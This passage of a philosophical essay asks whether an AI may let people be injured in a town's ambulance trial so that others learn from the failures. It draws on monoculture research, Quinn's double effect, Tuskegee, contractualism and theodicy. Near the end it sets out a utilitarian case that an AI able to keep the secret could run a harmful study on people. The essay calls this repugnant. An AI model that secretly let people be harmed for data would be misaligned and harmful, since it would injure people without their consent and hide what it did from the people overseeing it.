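Even a perfect forecast could leave the AI unsure what to do. Suppose 70% of residents now oppose replacing a doctor's visits with video appointments, and the AI knows that 70% will approve after five years, partly because they will have stopped expecting a doctor to visit. The AI would still have to decide which majority to respect. A trial wouldn't settle this, but it would let people who had lived under both systems argue about it.

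This is the best remaining reason to accept premises 1 and 2, but it gives little support to tolerating the injuries. Residents could learn what they think of seeing doctors by video while the AI rescued every patient the system was about to fail. Rescue would spoil the experiment only if the danger were part of what people wanted to experience, as it may be for some mountaineers. Mountaineers usually choose that danger for themselves, so anti-paternalism already supports letting them face it.

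### When everyone has the same adviser

A hundred councils that all rely on one AI could end up worse off than if each used its own judgment, even if the AI predicts better than any of them. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed how this can happen when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, a situation they called algorithmic monoculture, after farmland with only one crop. A single crop is vulnerable to an unexpected disease, but they proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

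In their model, employers hire from the same pool of applicants. Suppose, for example, that two towns each need an ambulance director, and only one of the three candidates is good. The towns choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. A human panel ranks the good candidate first 55% of the time, second 25% and third 20%. An AI does better, at 62%, 20% and 18%.

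If both towns use the AI, they have the same ranking, so one of them hires her whenever she is in the top two places, which is 82% of the time. If each town uses its own panel, the first town hires her 55% of the time. When it doesn't, the second town's panel ranks her above the one remaining rival 67.5% of the time, so the chance that one of the towns hires her is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.675, or 85%. But each town improves its own chances by switching to the AI, whatever the other does, so both switch, and each ends up less likely to hire her than if both had kept their panels.

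This penalty disappears if the AI is accurate enough. If it ranked her first 70% of the time and second 20%, one or the other of two towns using it would hire her 90% of the time. Monoculture is therefore a stronger objection to an AI that is slightly better than people than to one that is far better.

Shared mistakes can do more damage when the AI also decides which ideas anyone may try. Suppose it rejects a good idea for emergency care. If all hundred towns obey, nobody tries it. If their councils decide independently and each has just a 5% chance of trying it, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. The councils would also try many bad ideas, and people would be injured, so their independence is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong often enough.

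The towns might share values as well as mistakes. Pourdavood gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries disagree most. Its answers were closest to those of Northern European and English-speaking countries, but on most questions they fell outside the range of all 90 countries in the comparison. When a user asking for advice mentioned living in Nigeria or Japan, Claude changed its tone but hardly its position. If every council asked such a model whether safety matters more than privacy or human company, they might all get an answer that few of their residents would give.

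### Evidence that AI narrows variation

Several studies suggest that AI is already making people's work and ideas more alike. They are about AI that assists people, so they bear only indirectly on premise 3, which is about whether preventing harm reduces variation. A popular writing assistant could reduce variation without preventing any injuries, and an AI that blocks dangerous trials need not advise anyone.

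In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked language models 100 open-ended questions, collecting 50 answers per question from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where near-copies score close to 1 and answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82, and two versions of one company's model wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. A council that consulted several AIs might therefore not get several different opinions.

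Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same question will always resemble each other more than answers to unrelated ones. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, 20–32% of the pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8. Jiang's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that nobody collected human answers for comparison. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but people might often choose rivers too.

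Some of the similarity is easy to reduce. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, had models search the web for a few random nouns and connect what they found to the question. This raised one model's score for distinct answers from 2.65 to 3.41. An AI that served a hundred towns could do something similar for each, if someone thought to ask for variety.

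For *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues studied scientists' actual work, training a language model to identify research that had used AI and applying it to 41.3 million papers. Scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.85 times as many citations as those who don't, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute's *New Research Shows How AI Tools Are Expanding Individual Capabilities*. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics studied and 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues explain that AI-assisted work moves towards the areas with the most data. If so, individual scientists gain by adopting AI while science as a whole explores less, much like the two towns hiring a director.

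A 4.63% reduction is fairly small, and these comparisons are between researchers who chose to use AI and those who didn't. AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect in one field. Hill and Stein found that after its release, basic research on proteins whose shapes had been unknown rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins whose shapes were already known. AlphaFold supplied information where there had been little, so people could explore more widely. Whether AI narrows a field may depend on whether it makes familiar or unfamiliar options easier to pursue.

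*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI and its users could lead each other into a lasting mistake. In the paper's model, many people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations, and one AI adviser learns from all their estimates. Each person treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that person already told it. The AI then learns from the person's increased confidence and passes it on to everyone. A trust of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and each user's trust in the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 users, the threshold is a trust of 0.1 in each direction (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1).

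The AI in this model has no evidence except what people tell it. A real AI with access to every town's injury figures could correct a popular error, and Qiu and colleagues accept that independent knowledge and fact-checking counteract lock-in. They also found in real ChatGPT conversations that the variety of ideas in people's messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower. In other cases variety increased over time, which they think may be because people learned to use the models in more ways.

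### Skills that people stop using

People who rely on AI may also become less able to experiment without it. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) summarises a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which people who study their own problems also add to shared general knowledge. When AI gives them good advice on those problems, they study less, and the shared knowledge shrinks or, in the worst case, gradually disappears. The towns would then lose the people who understand emergency care well enough to invent a new way of running it.

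The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for growths that may become cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had started using AI to highlight suspicious spots. In the three months before the AI arrived, experienced doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, when the doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

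The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. The centres did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. Still, the result is a warning for any town whose crews might one day have to work without their AI.

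In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord argues that even correct guidance weakens people's ability to choose for themselves, because they get no practice in judging. He cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without it, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose version gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam as students who had never had AI. To keep councils inventive, an AI could similarly let each council draft its own plan first, then point out where the plan was likely to injure someone.

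## Whether tolerating harm uses the victims as means

Letting the trial go ahead could be wrong even if the towns can't find out whether the new system works without running it, and even if the trial is a good bet for the hundred towns together. Premise 5 is that it is permissible to leave the victims unprotected for the sake of what others learn. The main objection is that this treats the victims as if they were there for other people's benefit.

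### The objection

In 1785 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant set out what philosophers call the formula of humanity: treat humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. A passenger uses a bus driver as a means of getting to work, but not merely as a means, because he pays his fare and wouldn't force her to drive if she had quit. To instrumentalize a person is to treat her merely as a means to someone else's benefit.

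Two American philosophers later made a related complaint about adding up gains and losses across different people. John Rawls argued in 1971 that utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most total well-being, treats a society as if it were one large person. Someone who has a painful operation to avoid worse pain later is better off overall, because she gets both the pain and the relief. When a society makes the same trade, one person may get the pain and another the relief. Robert Nozick added in 1974 that a society is not a being that can make a sacrifice for its own good. There are only separate people, each with one life, and sacrificing one of them uses him for the others. The sum for the hundred towns sets 17 expected injuries against 2,000, but no single person experiences both the loss and the gain.

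On this objection, the AI uses a person as a means if it could spare her a serious injury while giving up almost nothing itself, but lets her suffer the injury without her consent because of what other people will gain. A larger gain for others doesn't make this permissible. On a more moderate version, only a very much larger gain would.

### Quinn's two cases

The difficult word in these conditions is "because", since many decisions leave someone without help while others benefit, and most of them aren't exploitation. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, explores the difference with two medical cases. In both, doctors face a new, life-threatening disease and lack the resources to investigate it and treat everyone properly. In Direction of Resources, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the stubborn cases untreated. In Guinea Pig, they leave the stubborn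 cases untreated to learn more about the disease. In both cases, the doctors expect to do the same amount of good in the long run, and the untreated patients neither know about the decision nor consent to it.

Guinea Pig seems worse, although the doctors in both cases only withhold treatment. Quinn thinks this is because the patients play different parts in the doctors' plans. In Direction of Resources, the untreated patients play no part. The doctors would have been glad if these patients had never caught the disease, and would still have treated the others. But the Guinea Pig doctors need their patients to be sick and stay sick, because otherwise they would have no study. Quinn calls this direct agency. The agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves his purpose, and they come to harm as a result. Quinn thinks this is harder to justify than causing the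 same harm incidentally, because the agent also presumes, offensively, that the victim is available for his purposes.

Quinn was revising the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when causing it as a means would be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, he held that direct agency might sometimes be permissible but needs a larger benefit to justify it.

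The two cases aren't perfectly matched, because Direction of Resources benefits patients who are ill now, while Guinea Pig presumably benefits mainly people who will fall ill later. Some of the unease about Guinea Pig may therefore come from passing over a current patient for the sake of future ones. An AI that tolerated injuries for their long-run lessons could raise both the worry about using victims as means and the worry about neglecting present people for future ones.

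### Tuskegee

A real case came close to Guinea Pig. In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began studying untreated syphilis among Black men in Macon County, Alabama. The study started with 399 men who had the disease and 201 who didn't, according to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The researchers recruited men who already had syphilis, according to the CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*, and did not infect anyone on purpose.

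Brandt (1978), in *Racism and Research*, reports that the doctors saw themselves as observers of a "study in nature", since they assumed the men would never get treatment anyway. They expected the study to take six months. The men would take part only if offered treatment, however, so the doctors told them they were ill and promised free care. To keep them coming, the doctors gave most of them an ineffective mercury ointment and described a painful diagnostic spinal tap as a special treatment.

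The study lasted forty years. In the early 1940s the army's draft boards began ordering men with syphilis to get treated. Health officials asked the local board to leave 256 men in the study off its treatment list, and the board agreed, according to the Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel's *Report on Charge I* (1973). Penicillin was the treatment of choice by 1943, but the researchers never offered it to the men. In 1950 O. C. Wenger, one of the study's doctors, wrote that "we have contributed to their ailments and shortened their lives". He concluded that the doctors owed it to the dead to make this the best study possible.

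In 1969 a committee reviewed the study in an afternoon and let it continue. The government stopped it only in 1972, after newspapers reported on it. Brandt writes that 74 of the test subjects were still alive, and that at least 28 and perhaps more than 100 had died directly from advanced syphilis. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that 40 wives had caught the disease and 19 children had been born with it.

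The draft list is the most instructive part of this history for the town case. Once the men's untreated disease became the data, curing them threatened the study, and people who had called themselves observers started preventing treatment. An AI that valued the towns' failures as evidence would have a similar reason to see a rescue as spoiling the results.

Tuskegee was also worse than anything the argument for tolerating harm requires. The doctors lied for decades, and Brandt shows that they relied on racist assumptions, such as that Black men wouldn't seek treatment, even as the men came eagerly for it. An AI could instead publish what it knows and treat every town alike. But the advisory panel objected to more than the lies, judging separately that the men should have had penicillin. It also called the results "disproportionately meager" for the risks. Most of the men had obtained some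 treatment from other doctors, so it wasn't even a study of untreated syphilis. Tuskegee therefore clearly shows what such a study can turn into, but it can't settle whether one that taught doctors a great deal would have been wrong.

### Would the trial be as useful if nobody got hurt?

A simple way to apply Quinn's distinction to the town is to ask whether the AI would still get what it wanted if nobody got hurt. The answer depends on why the AI lets the trial run, and it could have several reasons that all lead to the same injuries.

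If the AI holds back because it thinks running the ambulances is the council's business, it would lose nothing if every patient came through unharmed. The injuries are a by-product of leaving people free, much like the deaths in Direction of Resources, so the charge that it uses the victims as means is weak. But double effect doesn't excuse a harm just because it is a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that plausible versions also require agents to minimize the harm they foresee, and cites Michael Walzer's argument that they must accept some extra risk or give up some benefit to do so. An AI that respects the council's authority can let the trial start and still rescue a patient whom the system is about to fail.

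The AI may instead hope that the new system will work. All of the 2,000 prevented injuries in the sum come from the 10% chance of success, and success means fewer injuries, so the AI has no use for the injuries here either. It does have a use for the patients, because the towns learn from whatever happens to them. By Quinn's definition, that seems to be enough for direct agency if any patients are harmed.

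Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that this definition covers too much. In their example, Jack wants Sam out of the library so that he can ask Mary for a date without embarrassment. He gets Sam to go to a coffeehouse by making up a story about music there, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purposes and wronged him slightly by lying, and Sam was harmed as a result. Yet Jack is hardly comparable to the Guinea Pig doctors. The AI that hopes for success is somewhere between Jack and those doctors, because it doesn't want anyone to get hurt but, unlike Jack, expects that people will.

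Finally, the AI may value the failure itself. Suppose five other towns are about to adopt the same plan. They would ignore a warning but would drop the plan if they saw it fail. Letting the trial run would cause 20 injuries and prevent 100. This benefit depends on people getting hurt, because if the AI quietly rescued every patient, the five towns would see nothing wrong and go ahead. Since the injuries provide the information, the AI is using the victims just as the doctors do in Guinea Pig.

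The AI might object that it needs only the bad figures, not the injuries. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about a terror bomber, who attacks civilians to break the enemy's will but strictly needs them only to seem dead until the war ends. Quinn designed his definition to deal with this excuse. It is enough that the bomber intends the civilians to be caught in the explosion and that this harms them. The excuse would be better if the AI could get the figures without the injuries, for example by publishing every failure it caught in time, but then it ought to do that instead.

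Defences of tolerating harm often appeal to what societies learn from their mistakes, which treats injuries as evidence. A policy justified this way is closer to Guinea Pig than one justified by the towns' freedom or by the hope that an experiment will succeed. An AI could give any of these reasons for its policy, so what it does when a rescue would distort the data is a better sign of its real reason.

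### The AI only allows the harm

One reply is that the AI injures nobody. The council chose the plan and its crews carry it out, while the AI merely stands by. In a companion paper published the same year under the same main title, Quinn (1989) himself defends the view that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. (Theologians have long disputed whether a similar distinction could excuse a God who permits suffering.)

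But the doctors in Guinea Pig also only withhold help, as did the Tuskegee doctors at the start. If allowing harm were always excusable, neither group would have been wrong to withhold it. The distinction between doing and allowing harm may show that letting the trial run is less bad than injuring 20 people directly, but not that it is permissible.

McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that Quinn applies his objection to withholding help only where the victims already have a right to that help. McMahan thinks this is too lenient. He imagines a passer-by who finds an accident victim in need of first aid. Giving it would expose her to a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catching a fatal disease, and McMahan thinks she may refuse for that reason. He then imagines that she is willing to take the risk until she notices the victim's organ donor card. Two of her friends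 need transplants, so she holds back and calls an ambulance, knowing that the victim will live just long enough for surgeons to use his organs. The victim dies whichever reason she has, but McMahan finds it especially objectionable to let him die for his organs. She still doesn't have to save him, since she could decline because of the risk.

The AI has fewer excuses than the passer-by, because preventable harm is by definition harm that it could stop with little sacrifice. Respect for the council's authority might excuse letting the trial begin, but it is a poor excuse for saying nothing when an unconscious patient is about to lose the use of her legs and a message to the paramedic would prevent it.

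The patients may also have a right to the AI's help even by Quinn's stricter standard. McMahan says such a right can come, for example, from a promise, from payment or from being to blame for someone's need. An AI that normally stops accidents has in effect promised to keep doing so, and people will have arranged their lives around it. If it stays silent during the trial, it is more like a lifeguard who leaves his post than a stranger on the beach.

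### A gain for everyone in advance

Perhaps the victims have no complaint if the policy was good for them when the AI adopted it. This idea belongs to contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes the ex ante view, which judges a policy by the value each person can expect from it beforehand and favors whoever has the strongest claim. The paper argues that contractualists should instead adopt the ex post view, which looks at the harm people actually suffer.

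In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Each child's parents would have good reason to prefer the riskier vaccine, so the ex ante view allows a government to choose it, although about 1,000 children will die. If doctors knew beforehand which children the riskier vaccine would fail to save, those children would have an overwhelming claim against its use.

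This reply works only for residents who gain from the trial, and in the town example not everyone does. If each town has 50,000 people, the 17 extra injuries expected in the trial town add a risk of about 1 in 2,900 for each resident. The town needs 17 more years to make up for those injuries, so residents who stay for twenty years come out slightly ahead, but someone with only ten years left to live does not.

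The result is different if the AI adopts its policy before anyone knows which town will go first, when each is equally likely. The added risk per resident is then a hundred times smaller, about 1 in 294,000. If every town copies a success, each resident's risk over the following twenty years falls by about 1 in 2,500. Even for residents with only ten years left to live, the reduction in risk is about 59 times the added risk. This is a strong argument for a general policy that chooses the first town by lottery, but a much weaker one for letting this particular town go ahead.

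Frick accepts that a plan can be wrong even if it improves everyone's prospects in advance. Suppose a lottery would pick a few people for lethal experiments that could cure a disease threatening everyone. Each person might improve her chances of survival by agreeing to this, but forcing the losers into the laboratory still seems wrong. Frick proposes a decomposition test. Roughly, if a plan has several steps, the agent must be able to justify each step to everyone affected, given what the agent knows when taking it. The lottery might pass this test, but the experiments wouldn't, because by then the agent would know who the victims are.

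An AI's foresight makes this test harder to pass. When the trial begins, the AI may know only that about 20 extra people will probably get hurt. Months later, it may see that a doctor on a video call is missing the signs of a spinal injury in one particular man, and that the crew is about to move him. If the AI keeps quiet, it can't justify its silence to him as a good bet for him. So the ex ante argument could justify allowing the trial to start, but it doesn't support withholding a rescue from someone the AI can identify.

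The AI could try to escape this conclusion by not working out who would get hurt, so that the risk remained statistical. This is surely a bad reason for allowing an injury, since the 20 victims will be hurt just as badly whether or not the AI knows who they are. It also points to a weakness in the ex ante view. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that such views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who someone is.

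The ex post view doesn't have this problem, but it seems to forbid too much. Air travel will eventually kill someone on the ground, and that person loses far more than any passenger would by having to take a train, yet few people think flying should be illegal. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they live with. John (2014) argues in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that the ex ante view explains many judgments about public health but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

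*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view also can't explain why society owes compensation to the victims of useful but risky practices. If the policy was acceptable to a patient because it improved her prospects, it is unclear what claim she has left once she is injured. Most people would say she has a strong claim, which suggests that better prospects beforehand don't cancel the complaint of someone who is later harmed.

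### Consent

McMahan treats consent as something that can remove the objection to using a person. If a patient knows the odds and volunteers for the new system anyway, the AI isn't presuming that she is available for its purposes, because she has made herself available. (Kant himself might not have been satisfied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* explains that he thought a person could treat even herself merely as a means, for example by lying.)

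Most of the town's patients, however, haven't consented. A council's vote binds the people who opposed it, but it doesn't show that they agreed. Nor does staying in the town after the vote, since many people can't easily move. The Tuskegee advisory panel rejected a similar argument. Reports on the study had stressed that the men came forward voluntarily for examination, and the panel answered that "submitting voluntarily is not informed consent".

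Children can't consent. Parents can agree to a treatment for their child's own good, but it is doubtful that they can expose her to a serious risk so that other towns can learn. An unconscious driver can't consent either, and the AI may know things about his prospects that nobody has told him.

*The Prohibition of instrumentalization* argues for a weaker standard, under which people treat someone as a mere means when she has no reason to agree to their use of her. This standard partly supports the trial, because residents who expect to stay for decades do have a reason to agree. But the answer depends on when one asks. Before the trial, the driver from out of town has a small chance of crashing there and a larger chance of benefiting if the trial succeeds and his own town copies it. Once he is on the stretcher and the AI is watching the crew make a mistake, he has every reason to want it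 to speak up.

Informed consent might also change the experiment. If the AI told each patient what it expected to happen to her, those facing the worst outcomes would choose the old system. The towns would learn less about the new system's failures, but the patients who remained in it would be volunteers.

### The people a discovery would have saved

Blocking a trial that would have succeeded has victims too, because the towns could have avoided up to 20,000 serious injuries over twenty years. The people who suffer these injuries are as real as those injured in a failed trial, and they have the same kind of claim, since each loses the use of her legs or something just as serious. Someone who cares about people as separate individuals can't dismiss them as a mere total.

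They can't say that the AI used them. It doesn't need anyone to have a spinal injury under the old system, and it would be pleased if nobody did. On Quinn's view, their injuries are therefore easier to justify than the same number of injuries in a trial that the AI allows for its lessons. But their injuries still count morally, and a large enough difference in numbers could outweigh the objection to using people, unless that objection is absolute.

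Suppose using someone is permissible only if the benefit is at least *w* times the harm. If every town copies a success, the trial prevents 2,000 injuries for the 17 suffered, a ratio of about 118, so it passes for any *w* up to 118. If the chance of copying is only 12%, the ratio falls to 14. If the towns copy 30% of successes and 25% of failures, and drop the failures after a year, the trial prevents a net 150 injuries after counting the copied failures, and the ratio is about 9. Someone who thinks *w* should be 10 would allow the trial under the first two assumptions but not the third. Quinn gives no number, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose one with much confidence.

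Many of the people who benefit may belong to a later generation. In the twentieth year, some of the patients whom a success protects will be teenagers born after the trial. Their injuries matter just as much. But we can't assume, as we usually do, that burdens and benefits even out over a lifetime, because people born after the trial share none of its risk, and some of those who took the risk die before the benefit arrives. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* makes this criticism of Tuskegee, where one group bore extreme risk and an entirely different group received the benefits.

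The AI can often avoid choosing between present and future patients by rescuing patients during the trial and publishing what would otherwise have happened to them. The claim of future patients is therefore a good reason not to block trials too readily, but a reason to withhold rescue only in the rare case where a rescue would leave the towns unable to tell what the trial had shown.

### Parfit's doubts

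The British philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that treating someone merely as a means is what makes an act wrong. In *On What Matters* (2011), he describes a gangster who sees a coffee seller only as a source of coffee and would rob her if it were worth the trouble. The gangster's attitude is terrible, but he does nothing wrong when he pays for his coffee and leaves.

*Parfit's Mere Means Principles* (2013), a blog post, describes how Parfit tried to repair the principle that it is wrong to treat anyone merely as a means. An agent could satisfy that principle by giving someone a tiny amount of consideration, so Parfit extends it to forbid coming close to treating people merely as means. But an egoist who saves a drowning man only for the reward also treats the man merely as a means, and the egoist does the right thing, though for a bad reason. Parfit therefore considers a narrower principle,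 which forbids such treatment only when the act is also likely to harm the person.

Other philosophers have found similar difficulties. Kerstein (2009), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, points out that on one interpretation a tennis player wrongs her opponent when she tries to win the tournament by beating him. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, objects that one defence of double effect would imply that it is wrong even to benefit people as a means. These examples suggest that the objection depends largely on the harm, and less than it seems to on the use of the victims.

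If Parfit is right, an AI's reasons might not affect whether it may let the trial run. The same 20 people get the same injuries whether the AI lets the trial run to respect the council or to collect data. That would undermine the contrast between Quinn's cases, but it wouldn't help the AI much. Whether or not the AI used them, the victims could complain that it let them suffer a serious injury without their consent when it could easily have prevented it.

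An AI's reasons also matter in practice, even if they don't make a single act right or wrong, because it applies its policy to thousands of cases. An AI that tolerates injuries to respect people's choices will welcome a safer way to respect them, whereas one that wants the data may avoid it. Parfit makes a related point about two scientists who experiment on animals. One uses whatever methods work best, however painful, while the other avoids causing pain even when this makes her experiments less effective. Both use the animals as a means, but only the first treats them *merely* as a means. By this standard, an AI that gave up some information whenever doing so could save a patient would have a fair defence against the charge of treating patients merely as a means.

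### A consequentialist's answer

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can reject the objection more directly. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart did so in 1973. He thought it made sense to endure the pain of a visit to the dentist to avoid a worse toothache, and he saw no good reason not to choose a similar pain for Jones if that were the only way to spare Robinson the toothache. Someone who agrees with Smart can accept the separateness of persons, in the sense that each person feels only their own pain, but deny that it makes one person's injury count for more than another's. If an AI blocks the trial to avoid being complicit in harm, more people end up unable to walk.

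This is a serious answer because accepting the objection would mean that some people bear injuries others could have spared them. But it is less favourable to tolerating harm than it first appears. A consequentialist counts the 20 injuries in full, so she must want the AI to prevent as many as it can without losing information that matters more. She would also have condemned the Tuskegee study, because doctors learned very little from the deaths of men whom penicillin could have saved.

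She also has to count what happens when people find out. *Prioritizing syphilis control* cites an analysis in which the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study was correlated with greater mistrust of medicine, delays in seeking care, and higher mortality among Black men in the United States. The correlation doesn't prove that the disclosure caused these deaths, but if residents learned that their AI sometimes let people get hurt to collect data, they might avoid the ambulance service, and more people could die than the experiments had saved.

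But this reason depends on people finding out. If an AI were certain that it could keep the secret, and that the lessons of a well-run Guinea Pig study would save more people than the study harmed, then by Smart's reasoning it should go ahead. Smart accepted that utilitarianism could have such repugnant implications. Many people take them as a reason to reject utilitarianism. They are especially troubling when the agent could keep secrets far better than the Public Health Service did.

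## How theologians have argued about permitted harm

Philosophers and theologians have argued for centuries about why God, if he is all-powerful and perfectly good, permits harm that he could prevent. This is the problem of evil, and an explanation of God's reasons is called a theodicy. Believers have defended their theodicies with general principles about when a good agent may permit harm, and critics have tested these principles on cases of terrible harm. Some of the principles would apply to an AI whether or not God exists.

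Mill was sympathetic to experiments but had no patience with theodicies, which he called "a jesuitical defense of moral enormities". The philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2005) quotes this passage in *The Problem of Evil* and complains that Mill scorned the arguments instead of answering them.

In *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), the British philosopher Richard Swinburne gives one of the fullest theodicies. He thinks, roughly, that God may allow an evil if he has the right to, if allowing it is the only permissible way to get some good, if he does whatever else that good requires, and if the expected gain exceeds the harm. An AI would have to meet similar conditions. In effect, premise 3 is that there is no other way to get the variation, premise 4 is that the gain is large enough, and premise 5 is that the AI may leave the victims unprotected.

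### Danger and responsibility

In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), John Hick argued that God made people unfinished so that they could become good through their own choices, an idea he traced to the second-century bishop Irenaeus. Hick thought they could do this only in a world with real dangers. He imagined a world without danger, where a child who fell from a height would float to the ground and money stolen from a bank would be replaced. Nobody there could be brave, because there would be nothing to fear, or generous, because nobody would need anything. Science would also be impossible, because nature would not follow regular laws.

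Hick compares a dangerous world with a perfectly safe one, but an AI would not have to choose between those. If it prevented every spinal injury, people could still lose elections, jobs and friends, and they would need courage to face all of these losses. Hick also admits that suffering crushes many people instead of improving them, and he relies on a life after death in which they can go on developing.

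Swinburne argues that people have little responsibility for one another unless they can harm as well as help. Someone who can surprise a friend with new photographic equipment, but can't make him unhappy or limit his education, has little responsibility for how the friend's life goes. Parents, too, have less responsibility if somebody always steps in when they neglect a child. Swinburne therefore sees a trade-off between giving some people more responsibility and protecting others from harm. He doesn't want the responsibility to be unlimited, and allows that there may be a good case for social workers watching over problem families, because a wider group of humans would still be responsible for the children. An AI that rescued patients under rules the towns had voted for would be rather like those social workers.

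He adds that if God usually helped the helpless whenever people failed to, people would stop taking the trouble, and would be rational to stop. Paramedics might likewise become careless if an AI caught all their mistakes. But tolerating harm could discourage helpers too. If residents believed that the AI allowed only the injuries that did more good than harm, they would have less reason to prevent one. Hick noticed this problem in God's case and argued that much suffering has to look undeserved and pointless, because otherwise nobody would feel compassion for the sufferer. An AI could avoid the problem by making clear that it holds back out of respect for the council and would be glad if someone else prevented the injury.

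Swinburne also holds that God must not give people choices that seem serious while secretly ensuring that those choices make no real difference. Applied to an AI, this principle would rule out secret rescues but not rescues that the AI discloses.

### Being of use

Responsibility mainly benefits the people who have it, who in the town are the councillors and not the injured patients. Swinburne answers that being of use to others is itself good for the person who suffers, even if she didn't choose it. His example is someone who dies in a train crash that leads to a better signalling system. The relatives often say that at least he didn't die in vain, and Swinburne thinks they are right to see this as good for him, although his death is still a tragedy. In a passage that Christian Thinktank reproduces, he says his opponents overestimate the badness of "mere pain" and grossly underestimate the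 value of being of use.

If he is right, people injured in a failed trial that warns other towns have the benefit of being of use, which patients injured under the old system lack. But the relatives are consoling themselves after a crash that nobody foresaw. They would hardly accept the same words from a signalman who had seen the trains approaching each other and kept quiet so that the railway could learn from the crash. The Tuskegee doctor who wanted to make the best possible study out of the men's deaths was also trying to make those deaths useful, after helping to shorten the men's lives. If being of use is so valuable, an AI could offer volunteers the chance to be of use.

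### Ivan Karamazov's refusal

The most famous protest against theodicy is in *Rebellion*, a chapter of Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha about a general who had his dogs tear a small boy to pieces in front of the boy's mother. Ivan can imagine that at the end of time the boy, the mother and the general will embrace, and everyone will understand why it had to happen. He refuses to accept a harmony that required the boy's suffering, and says he is returning his ticket. Trakakis (2021), in *‘And Therefore I Hasten to Return My Ticket’*, quotes a commentator who thought Ivan's words "changed the face of theology".

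Ivan then asks whether Alyosha would make everyone happy for ever if he had to torture one child to do it. Alyosha says he wouldn't, and he can't believe people would agree to be happy on those terms. People in the 99 towns that hope to benefit from the trial could ask themselves a similar question.

The trial is in one way harder to defend than the harmony Ivan rejects, because many patients hurt in a failed trial would gain nothing from it, whereas the boy would at least share in the harmony. But it is easier to defend in that its purpose is to prevent more injuries of the kind it may cause, while Ivan weighs a child's suffering against other people's happiness. Blocking the trial may also harm people, so refusing to let anyone suffer for others' benefit doesn't settle what to do. Ivan's protest is more persuasive against a trial whose only benefit would be a cheaper or more convenient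 service.

### Adams on making suffering good to the victim

The American philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams turned this kind of protest into a standard that a good God would have to meet. *Evil and the Limits of Theology* explains that she distinguishes God's goodness to the world as a whole from his goodness to each individual, and thinks a theodicy must account for both. She tests theodicies against horrendous evils, which give the people who suffer or commit them reason to doubt that their lives can have a positive meaning. Secular Frontier's *Marilyn McCord Adams on Horrendous Evils* (2014) quotes her examples, which include slow starvation, the Nazi death camps and accidentally killing or disfiguring the people one loves best. The last could happen to a councillor who votes for the new ambulance system, if that system contributes to his daughter's death or disfigurement when she crashes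 her car a week later.

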